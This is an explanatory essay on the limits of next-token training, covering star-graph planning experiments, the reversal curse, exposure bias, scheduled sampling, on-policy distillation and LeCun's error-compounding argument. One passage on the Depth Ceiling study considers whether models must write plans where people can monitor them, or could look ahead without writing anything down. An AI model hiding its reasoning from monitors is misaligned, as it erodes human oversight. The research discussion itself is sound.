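The model only has to choose once, at the start, between going to 3 and going to 5. Nothing near the start shows which is right, so the model has to trace the branch back from the goal, from 8 to 1 to 5. After that, each point has only one link leading out, so the model just looks it up.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 random graphs of a fixed shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer, got right. The last two columns cover a model that learned to write the path backwards from the goal and one that had to predict the whole path with dummy symbols in place of the earlier answer tokens.

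| Branches | Path length | Random guess | Normal training | Path written backwards | Earlier answer tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Normal training never did better than guessing a branch. A smaller transformer trained from scratch failed in the same way, and so did Mamba, which has a different design. This suggests that the transformer design is not the cause.

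Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the failure to teacher forcing, in which the model is given the true earlier tokens during training. Once it has the first step, it can predict the others by simple lookup, without using the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. To test for it, they gave trained models a random first step and let them continue. On graphs with up to ten branches, the models followed the random branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

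That leaves the first step as the only token from which the model could learn to trace a branch. Learning from it is hard because the prediction doesn't improve until the model gets a whole series of lookups right. If there were 10 candidate operations for each of 5 lookups, only one of the 100,000 combinations would improve the prediction. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, it again did no better than chance.

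Writing the path backwards removes the difficulty, because each point has only one link leading into it. Similarly, models learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when they wrote the last digit of the sum first, the order in which people carry. For ordinary prose, however, Bachmann and Nagarajan cite work in which training on reversed text made a model's perplexity worse.

They also conjectured that the problem extends to fiction. A model trained on stories might learn to wrap up a plot from earlier events, but not to plan those events with the ending in mind. They did not test this, and said it was unclear whether the failure affects everyday text generation.

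### What later work found about the star graph

Small changes to training make the task learnable on small graphs. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, traced part of the problem to how the graph is represented. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then trained small transformers on up to 100 million fresh examples. Standard training still failed, even on graphs of nine points. Training succeeded when Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the earlier answer tokens in the input, sometimes named a point partway along the branch as the target, or mixed branches of different lengths. Each change gives the model shorter versions of the same tracing problem, from which it can build up to the full one. None worked well on larger graphs.

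Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that the hard part is following links, not choosing between branches. The model first had to list the two ends of every branch. It learned to find all the starting points and end points but usually could not match them up, even though matching them only requires following links. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. Frydenlund concludes that the task is a poor test of planning and that the worry about stories is unfounded, or at least very limited.

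In an *FAQ* about the original work, Nagarajan agrees that mixing path lengths should solve the problem, that reinforcement learning or a chain of thought could too, and that language, unlike the star graph, has branches throughout. Nagarajan's remaining point is that next-token training may waste information in the data, so that a model needs more examples than it should.

Experiments in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) support that weaker claim. They compared two models with the same transformer design, one trained as an autoregressive model and the other as a masked diffusion model, which can fill in positions in any order. Both could learn the task, but the number of examples the autoregressive model needed grew much faster with the size of the graph. The diffusion model filled in the path from the goal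 backwards without being told to. When both models had to write the path backwards, or both had to predict only the first step, they needed about the same number of examples, so the diffusion model's advantage came from the freedom to choose an order.

Trainin and colleagues also trained the models to predict the graph's description, not only the path, and found that the autoregressive model depended on this extra training. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), an autoregressive baseline stayed at one-in-five accuracy on graphs with five branches, while standard masked diffusion was nearly perfect.

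An autoregressive model can get some of the same benefit while still predicting left to right. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the training data. In part of the data, they copied a later piece of the path and inserted it, between special markers, before the first step. On paths of length 5 with 2, 5 and 20 branches, accuracy rose from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 to 1.00 in all three cases, even when the model wrote the path directly at test time. With two branches of length 10, accuracy stayed at 0.50 when the model wrote the path directly but reached 0.91 when it first wrote an intermediate goal.

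Changing the training objective also helps. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that models trained to predict several future tokens at once did better than models trained on next-token prediction at path-finding, number puzzles and logical formulas. They also proved that, on a star graph, this objective leads a simplified two-layer transformer to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backwards.

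The result also depends on whether the graph is in the prompt or in the model's weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had the model memorise the links of one huge, fixed star graph during training, instead of giving it a new graph in every prompt. They then trained it to predict the first step for 75% of the branches and tested it on the rest. Next-token training worked in this setting, with accuracy as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 points.

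The likely reason is that the model had learned similar vectors for the points at the two ends of a branch, so it could find the right first step with one comparison instead of a series of lookups. The vectors became similar even when the training data contained only single links and no paths. It is still unclear why the model arranges its memory this way, as the title says.

### The reversal curse

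A related failure can occur when a model has seen a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained language models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a made-up name followed by a description of the person. The models could then give the description when prompted with the name, but when prompted with the description, they gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

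The same gap appeared with real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her famous son when given her name. A model can usually reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the problem lies in recalling facts learned in training.

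Next-token training explains much of this. A sentence of the form "A is B" trains the model to give B a high probability after A, but never to predict A from B. In principle the reverse answer is still available. By Bayes' rule,

p(A | B) = p(A) · p(B | A) / p(B)

so a program could try every person A, ask the model how likely B is for each, and pick the best. This takes one query for every candidate, while an ordinary answer has to come from a few forward passes. Like the formulas of Lin and colleagues, it is a case in which one conditional is easy and its reverse is expensive.

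The simplest remedy is to include both directions in the training data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to do this for their large graphs, where it was important for the model to memorise every link forwards and backwards. Smaller graphs may not need it.

Models that don't write in a fixed order may have less trouble recalling text in reverse. In its developers' 2025 tests, LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, beat GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a Chinese poem, but GPT-4o was much better at supplying the line after it.

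### Does choosing one token at a time mean planning one token ahead?

A language model generates one token at a time, but the computation that produces each token can also take later ones into account. Training encourages this because the network can use its internal results from earlier positions when it predicts later ones, so the training signal from a later token also adjusts the earlier computation.

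Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found direct evidence of such planning in verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers used a tool that breaks the network's activity into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The candidate for the last word therefore influenced the words before it.

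Changing the planned word changed the whole line, which is good evidence that the word had a causal role. But this evidence comes from one model and a form of writing in which the end of a line matters unusually much. The researchers also said that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used the star graph again to measure how many steps a model can look ahead. The model had to produce only the first step, in a single forward pass. Longer branches require tracing more steps. Each trained model saw branches of only one length, so it could not build up from shorter ones. The standard for passing at a given depth was lenient: a model had to do detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

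| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer managed three steps, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure. Far larger models added only a few more steps of depth, though they handled many more branches. The figure for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, is probably too low because Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it.

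Models seem to have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Those that learned on five-step problems could solve some problems of up to eight steps, but those trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also point to earlier work in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when their training included easy problems alongside hard ones. Models can also fail at carrying out the method. When Qwen 2.5 failed on longer branches, 95% of its wrong answers were points on the correct branch, as if it had stopped tracing too soon.

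Models that learned to trace the branch in a written chain of thought solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues argue that if similar limits hold for other kinds of reasoning, models will have to write out their complex plans, where people can monitor them. But the star graph is a special case because it offers no partial clues. Proofs and computer programs often do, and a model might use those clues to look further ahead without writing anything down.

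## Does training on human text prepare a model to read its own output?

In the path-finding experiments, models failed to learn to plan partly because training always supplied the correct earlier steps. The same practice creates a mismatch for every autoregressive model, which learns from text that people wrote but reads more and more of its own output as it generates. This seems to do little harm in short passages of ordinary prose, but it matters more in long outputs and in tasks where one wrong token can spoil the rest.

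### Why training runs in parallel and generation doesn't

During training, a program takes a passage of real text and has the model predict every token from the real tokens before it. The next-token loss is the log-perplexity described earlier, computed on this training text:

L = −[log p(x1) + log p(x2 | x1) + ... + log p(xn | x1, ..., xn-1)] / n

Training lowers this sum by adjusting the network's weights a little at a time. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat down". If the model gives "sat" a probability of 0.6 after "The cat", that token adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51, to the sum. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. In both cases the model makes its next prediction from "The cat sat", even if it would have written "ran", because training uses a method called teacher forcing, in which each prediction is based on the actual text.

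Because the program has the whole passage in advance, a Transformer can make all these predictions in one forward pass. Positions in a Transformer exchange information through attention, which computes the output at each position as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token. Without any restriction, the position that has to predict "cat" could draw on "cat" itself and copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting the weight on every later token to zero. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe the weights of such a model as a lower-triangular matrix. With made-up weights, the matrix for the example might look like this:

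| Position | The | cat | sat | down | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | cat |
| cat | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | sat |
| sat | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | down |
| down | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | end of text |

One pass over a 1,000-token passage therefore gives the model 1,000 predictions to learn from. During generation, the model can't make all its predictions in one pass, because the row for "sat" depends on a word the model has not written yet.

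### Where the mismatch comes from

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the human-written prefixes a model sees in training and the prefixes it generates itself in use. The term dates to a 2015 paper by Ranzato and colleagues. The worry is that one poor choice produces a prefix unlike anything in the training data, so the model predicts less well and is more likely to make another poor choice.

The next-token loss is sound in principle. He, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019, revised 2021) that minimising it also minimises the KL divergence between real text and the text the model would produce by sampling. A model that reached the lowest possible loss would write every prefix exactly as often as people do, so there would be no mismatch between the prefixes it trained on and the ones it generates.

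Real models fall short of that, and the loss measures only their predictions after real prefixes. If a model gives a nonsense word a probability of 1%, the loss rises slightly because this leaves less probability for the correct word. But the loss never measures what the model would write after the nonsense word.

He and colleagues give a small example of how this could go wrong. Suppose real texts are two letters long, and AA, AB, BA and BB are equally common. A badly fitted model starts with A 90% of the time and follows A with another A 90% of the time, but its probabilities after B are correct. Its probabilities after A are off by 0.4. Half of real texts start with A, so the model's average error on the second letter is 0.2. When it reads its own texts, 90% of which start with A, the average error is 0.36, or 1.8 times as large. He and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce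 such a model. Better predictions after B would suggest that B was more common in the training data, and then the model should also write B more often.

### Measurements that disagree

He and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia to test for exposure bias. They gave it the first 20 words of an article, and it continued from either the real text that followed or text it had sampled itself. These prefixes were 20 to 100 words long, and the researchers scored the next 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have done much better after real prefixes.

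The model continued real prefixes barely any better than prefixes it had written itself. On five automatic measures of quality and diversity, the ratio of its score after real prefixes to its score after its own ranged from 0.998 to 1.010. Human raters scored continuations of 60-word prefixes at 3.61 out of 5 when the prefix was real and 3.59 when the model had written it.

He and colleagues also compared individual predictions. This requires the true next-word probabilities, which nobody knows for Wikipedia, so they treated one trained model as the truth and trained a smaller model on text that the larger one generated. They measured how far the smaller model's predictions were from the larger model's, first after prefixes the smaller model had written and then after prefixes from the larger model's text. The ratio of the first distance to the second stayed between 1.000 and 1.027 and did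 not rise with prefix length. On the distance measure with the largest gap, the ratio was 1.027 after 30 words and 1.009 after 100.

Seriously damaged prefixes did make the output worse. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of real prefixes, the BLEU ratio rose to 1.06 for 20-word prefixes and 1.11 for 100-word ones. But the harm faded as the model kept writing. After a scrambled passage about Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam, it produced grammatical sentences about wing commanders. In a small translation test, the researchers forced a model to begin with "kids - ds", and it continued with "i got a little scared of technology", which was the right translation. They suspect that this ability to recover counteracts much of the exposure bias. They also acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix entirely would pass their test.

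Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated language modelling as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Teacher forcing then amounts to behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's choices only in situations the expert got into. The model therefore sees no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, like a learner driver who has only watched someone stay in lane.

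They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. At each step they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which served as the expert. If errors did not accumulate, the total divergence would grow in proportion to length. It grew faster, in a curve they describe as nearly quadratic. The table shows how far the total exceeded proportional growth under each decoding rule, and how much of the output consisted of repeated four-token sequences.

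| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, beam of 5 | 69.7% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61.0% | 90% |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.7% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39.4% | 19% |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.4% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 16% |

In human text, the share of repeats was 3%. The same model produced all six rows, so its perplexity on real text is the same in each. Arora and colleagues found that log-perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on real prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token during generation.

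### Can both results be right?

An excess error of 39% means that GPT-2's average error on its own text was 1.39 times its average error on real text. He and colleagues measured the same kind of ratio for individual predictions and found values from 1.000 to 1.027, but the experiments differed in several ways.

| | He and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Small Transformer, trained on text from the reference model | GPT-2, trained on general text |
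| Stand-in for the truth | Larger Transformer trained on Wikipedia | GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia |
| Longest text | 120 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Measure of error | Distances with a fixed maximum | KL divergence, with no maximum |
| Error ratio with plain sampling | 1.000 to 1.027 | 1.39 |

Length probably explains much of the gap. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so 39% at 512 tokens would correspond to about 9% at 120 tokens. That is still more than He and colleagues measured, and the choice of distance measure may explain some of the rest. He and colleagues used two measures, one of which was total variation distance. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.0001, that token adds about 4.3 to the KL divergence but only 0.25 to the total variation distance. A few very bad predictions can therefore dominate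 a KL average. The tested models also differed, since GPT-2 had not learned from its reference model's text and had more room to drift from Wikipedia's style.

Both results can therefore be right. A model reads its own output almost as well as real text when it samples about a paragraph of prose, but noticeably worse when it writes several paragraphs, particularly with greedy decoding or beam search. Even the larger figure is far below the theoretical worst case, in which the total error grows with the square of the length.

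Both reference models may also be unreliable on strange text, because they too learned from ordinary writing. GPT-2's greedy output kept repeating a sentence about the breaking of a blockade, and it isn't clear what the correct next-token probabilities would be after such repetition. Neither metric measures whether text is true, and the setting with the lowest excess error, a temperature of 1.2, produced a passage about General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish".

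### Audio tokens

Exposure bias is easier to see in tasks where each token has to be right. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained autoregressive models to turn tokens from a noisy recording into tokens for clean speech, then compared automatic transcripts of the output with transcripts of the clean recording. The table gives the word error rate in percent for three systems that convert sound into tokens.

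| Token system | True earlier tokens supplied | Model's own earlier tokens | Own tokens, after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 |
| DAC | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 |
| WavLM | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

Errors roughly doubled for EnCodec and DAC when the models had to read their own output. These systems represent each moment of sound with several tokens that the model predicts in parallel, so at least one is more likely to be wrong. The first column probably exaggerates the problem, because the true earlier tokens reveal part of the answer. He et al. warn against this comparison in tasks such as translation for the same reason.

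The refinement step, which turned off teacher forcing for the last five rounds of training, is better evidence. It cut EnCodec's error rate from 37.5% to 24.0%, though the extra training may account for some of the gain. The autoregressive model did worse than a non-autoregressive one (30.2%) before refinement and better afterwards.

### Mixing the model's own words into training

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed the earliest well-known remedy. In scheduled sampling, the model receives the true previous word with probability ε before each training prediction, and otherwise a word drawn from its own predictions. Training starts with ε at 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and gradually lowers it so that the model sees its own mistakes only once it predicts reasonably well.

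They tested the method on image captions, using 75,000 training images with five human captions each.

| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words instead of the model's | 29.2 |
| Model's own words throughout | 11.2 |

Scheduled sampling contributed to a winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition and raised sentence-parsing scores from 86.5 to 88.1. But training with random words in place of the model's own predictions produced part of the captioning gain, so some of the benefit may come from making the model less sensitive to noise rather than from practice with its own mistakes.

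Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that scheduled sampling has the wrong goal. It replaces some words in the prefix with words the model draws, but leaves the target unchanged. If the true text is "New York" and the model draws "Los" as the first word, training still rewards it for predicting "York" next.

In the two-city example, suppose ε is 0.5 and the model draws "New" and "Los" equally often. When the program keeps the true word "Los", the target is always "Angeles", but when the model draws "Los", the target comes from an unrelated text and is "York" half the time. The two cases are equally common, so the best prediction after "Los" is 0.75 for "Angeles" and 0.25 for "York". A model that fits this objective perfectly therefore writes a nonexistent city a quarter of the time. As ε approaches 0, this rate rises to half, the same as when a program chooses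 the two words separately.

Huszár concluded that the method pushes models to ignore the prefix. This may make them less sensitive to earlier mistakes, but only by weakening the dependence that keeps text consistent. Huszár suggested that the good captioning results may have come from stopping training before the model had fully learned the flawed objective. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021), a survey, also describes a 2017 criticism that the training signal does not distinguish a local error from one that causes later errors.

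Scheduled sampling also prevents a Transformer from using the causal mask to train on a whole passage in one pass, because each input may depend on an earlier prediction. This dependence did not slow the recurrent networks used in 2015, which read their training text one token at a time anyway.

### Rewarding whole outputs

A target that no longer fits the prefix is a problem only if training needs a target for every token. Ranzato and colleagues (2015) removed that need with sequence-level training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete output, a program scores it with a measure such as BLEU, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the model writes every prefix itself, the prefixes in training are the same kind as those in use.

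Current reasoning models learn in a similar way, with a reward based on checking their final answer to a mathematics problem or the code they write. This gives them practice in recovering from their own mistakes. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that teacher forcing never provides this practice, because it replaces every wrong prediction with the true token before the model makes the next one. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest that models recover their grammar and topic even without such practice. Noticing and correcting a wrong step in a calculation is a different and harder skill.

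The drawback of reinforcement learning is that a single reward has to cover thousands of tokens. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *O²PD* that the signal can nearly vanish when all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation supplies a training signal for every token. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) traces the method for language models to two earlier systems, GKD and MiniLLM, and to a practical recipe from the company Thinking Machines Lab. The older kind of distillation described earlier, for one-pass translation models, trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so it leaves the exposure bias in place.

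The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence. If q is the student's probability for a token and p the teacher's, the loss at each position is

KL(q, p) = sum over tokens of q · log(q / p)

Suppose that after "The cat" the student gives "sat" 0.6 and "ran" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The loss is positive because of "ran", which the student writes four times as often as the teacher would. Huszár argued in 2015 that this direction of the divergence suits text generation better than the next-token loss, because it penalises a model for writing things that real text would not contain. Computing it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, which is unknown, but a teacher model provides an estimate.

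The drawback is that the student must generate its training text one token at a time. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that takes less computation, for models that answer questions about images. The researchers first observed that the gap between a model's accumulated error on real prefixes and on its own widened as answers got longer. Their method keeps the real prefix but draws four candidate next tokens from the student at each position, then trains the student to match the teacher's predictions after each candidate. A modified causal mask hides the candidates from one another, so a single pass processes them all. Together with a change to how the student learns to process images, this improved results by 2.6% over ordinary distillation.

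### When the teacher has to read the student's text

On-policy distillation moves part of the mismatch to the teacher, which must now make predictions from text it did not write. Zu and colleagues measured the effect on 500 mathematics problems. Working alone, a student with 1.7 billion parameters solved 73.8% and a teacher with 4 billion solved 85.8%. When each model finished solutions the other had begun, the student did better the more the teacher had written, and the teacher did worse the more the student had written.

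This effect is larger than the one He and colleagues found in prose, but it combines two causes. The student's text is unfamiliar to the teacher, and it may also contain mistakes that the teacher has to notice and undo. Mistakes seem to matter a great deal. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that when a teacher took over from an incorrect student solution, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the student's text got longer. The paper's method therefore trains the student on the whole answer when it is correct and only on the first part when it is wrong.

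Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested what happens when mistakes dominate the training data. They selected 904 mathematics problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter student model often got wrong and applied on-policy distillation to those alone. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. Their explanation is that a teacher given a wrong solution tends to predict how it would continue, which reinforces the error.

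The size of the drop is uncertain. Much of the testing used just 30 competition problems, and three training runs of one configuration changed accuracy by 0, −6.7 and −20 points. The same procedure raised a weaker student model's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%. The model, the problems and their difficulty all differed, so it is unclear which of them caused the different result.

Several groups now train mainly on the beginning of each answer, where fewer of the student's errors have accumulated. Zu and colleagues trained on the first 20% of each answer and found that the student's predictions also moved closer to the teacher's in the remaining 80%. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stopped the student's generation early and matched the results of full on-policy distillation with 2 to 47 times less computation.

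*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead adapts the teacher before distillation, training it to finish solutions that the student has begun and rewarding correct final answers. The teacher learns to recover from the student's mistakes without imitating them. On average, students that learned from it did better on mathematics benchmarks than students of an unadapted teacher.

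## Must errors compound with length?

Exposure bias may cause a model's mistakes to compound over a long answer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with length. His arithmetic is sound, but it assumes the model never recovers from a mistake. If the model sometimes corrects itself, its success rate can level off instead. According to the theory of imitation learning, errors need not grow with length if the network can represent the source of its training text exactly, but otherwise they can.

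### LeCun's argument

Think of all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers on some of the branches. Suppose each token the model writes has a probability e of leaving those branches. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
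| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At a per-token error rate of e, half of all answers are still correct at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, or 69 tokens when e is 1%. Halving the error rate therefore only doubles this length.

*Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a keynote LeCun gave in 2023, includes the formula. LeCun (2024) repeated it in slides for a talk at Harvard, and LeCun (2025) did so again at New York University, this time adding the words "assuming independence of errors". Both sets of slides describe autoregressive models as "doomed" and the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, favours a different design that learns an abstract model of how the world changes and uses it to plan, according to a report on the 2025 talk in the trade publication PPC Land.

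*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), a blog post about a 2024 interview, LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether training might instead make the process self-correcting.

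Independence matters less than the other two assumptions. By the chain rule, the probability that every token is right is exactly

(1 − e1) · (1 − e2) · ... · (1 − en)

where each factor uses the chance of an error at that position when all the earlier tokens are right. The product shrinks exponentially whenever those chances stay above some fixed level, whether or not errors are independent. It shrinks much more slowly if they fall towards zero. If the chance at position t were 0.1/t, it would be 10% at the first token and 0.1% at the hundredth. An answer would then be free of errors 59% of the time at 100 tokens and still 37% of the time at 10,000.

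Error rates can also rise as an answer gets longer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every earlier error makes later ones more likely, so the error rate grows by a constant factor at each step. With a starting rate of 1% and a factor of 1.02, it would reach about 7% at step 100. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit it to data. However, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones on repetitive tasks.

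### A wrong step and a right answer

The formula gives the chance that a model makes no errors at all, whereas a user usually cares whether the final answer is right. Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 writes "398". It then checks the result by adding 340 and 68, and gives the correct answer, 408, even though at least one earlier token was wrong.

This example makes it unclear what e should count. If e covers every mistake, as the usual figure of 1% suggests, an answer can contain mistakes and still end up correct, so the formula underestimates the chance of success. If e covers only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, the formula holds, but e may be very small, because a model can nearly always write that the previous line was wrong.

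Errors in some outputs can't be corrected later. A program that has to run exactly as written can't contain a faulty line followed by a note correcting it, and an agent that has deleted the wrong file may be unable to restore it. Even then, a model can often draft and check its work before it gives the final program or takes the action.

Majumdar (2026) proved in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that the chance of an acceptable output falls at least exponentially with length, even under a standard that can treat paraphrases as equivalent. But the proof depends on assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error and that the chance of a new unacceptable error stays above a fixed level at every step.

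Majumdar also considered a perfect checker that inspects the text from time to time and repairs any errors. This slows the decline, because each error affects later text only until the next inspection. Such checks suit computer code, where many constraints are local, such as matching brackets, better than poetry, where the quality of a line can depend on lines the model has yet to write.

### A model that can recover

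A small model with two states, "on track" and "off track", shows what recovery does to the curve. At each token, an answer that is on track goes off with probability a, and an answer that is off track returns with probability b. If P is the chance of being on track now, the chance after one more token is

P · (1 − a) + (1 − P) · b

P, the chance that an answer is on track, stops changing when the flow out equals the flow back, so P · a = (1 − P) · b. This gives P = b/(a + b). With a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, P is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. An answer spends on average 100 tokens on track before each slip and 10 tokens off track before each recovery, so it is on track for an average of 100 out of every 110 tokens.

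For an answer that starts on track, the chance after n tokens is

P(on track) = b/(a + b) + a/(a + b) · (1 − a − b)^n

The table uses a = 0.01 throughout and varies the recovery rate. The first row is LeCun's formula.

| Recovery rate b | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
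| 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

With a recovery rate of 0.1, 63% of answers have gone off track at least once by token 100, but only 9% are off track at that point. The long-run share of answers that are off track depends only on the ratio of a to b. A model that makes ten times fewer mistakes but takes ten times as long to recover from each one ends up with the same 9% off track.

These rates are illustrative, and real recovery is probably less regular. If one slip in 100 is permanent, such as a wrong assumption that the model never corrects, the chance of a correct answer again falls exponentially with length, but much more slowly. About 40% of 10,000-token answers would contain no permanent slip, whereas almost none would if the model never recovered. The reliability of a long answer therefore depends mostly on how often the model makes mistakes that it can't undo.

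Miranda suggests testing whether a recovery model of this kind fits success rates at different lengths better than the exponential formula. The test covers systems in which a separate program, such as a proof checker, can reject a bad step and have the model try again. Miranda argues that if the recovery model fits better, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker.

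### The exchange on LessWrong

Much of the informal debate took place in 2023 on the forum LessWrong, where *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* responds to a commenter called Razied, who agreed with LeCun. Razied argued that a model writing about a chess game may state that a player captured the queen when this didn't happen. Chess books rarely make such mistakes, so the model treats the statement as true, bases its next predictions on it and moves further from anything in its training data. Razied thought that fixing this would require a collection of model mistakes with human corrections many times larger than the internet.

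The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that LeCun was "trivially wrong" because inner monologue, now better known as chain of thought, works. A model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as well as rise as the text gets longer. This is a good objection to the assumption that models can't recover from errors, but it doesn't show how often they recover, or that they will do so in very long texts.

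Razied accepted the point about factual errors but restated the worry as drift away from the training distribution. Razied compared how probable typical human text and typical model text would be under the true distribution of human text, and concluded that the model's text becomes less probable, relative to the human text, by a constant factor with every token. The model would then have to make predictions from prefixes less and less like its training data.

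The calculation doesn't hold in general, because it assumes that the model's text is more random than human text. Suppose that each word of real text is "sat" with probability 0.6 and "ran" with probability 0.4, while the model uses 0.9 and 0.1. The average negative log-probability under the true distribution is 0.97 bits per word for real text and 0.80 for the model's. The model's text is therefore more probable than real text, because it uses the common word more often.

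Some drift is still unavoidable. In this example, the KL divergence of the model's text from real text grows by 0.33 bits per word, so you can tell from a long enough sample that the model uses "sat" too often. Any constant difference in the probabilities eventually makes the two kinds of text easy to tell apart.

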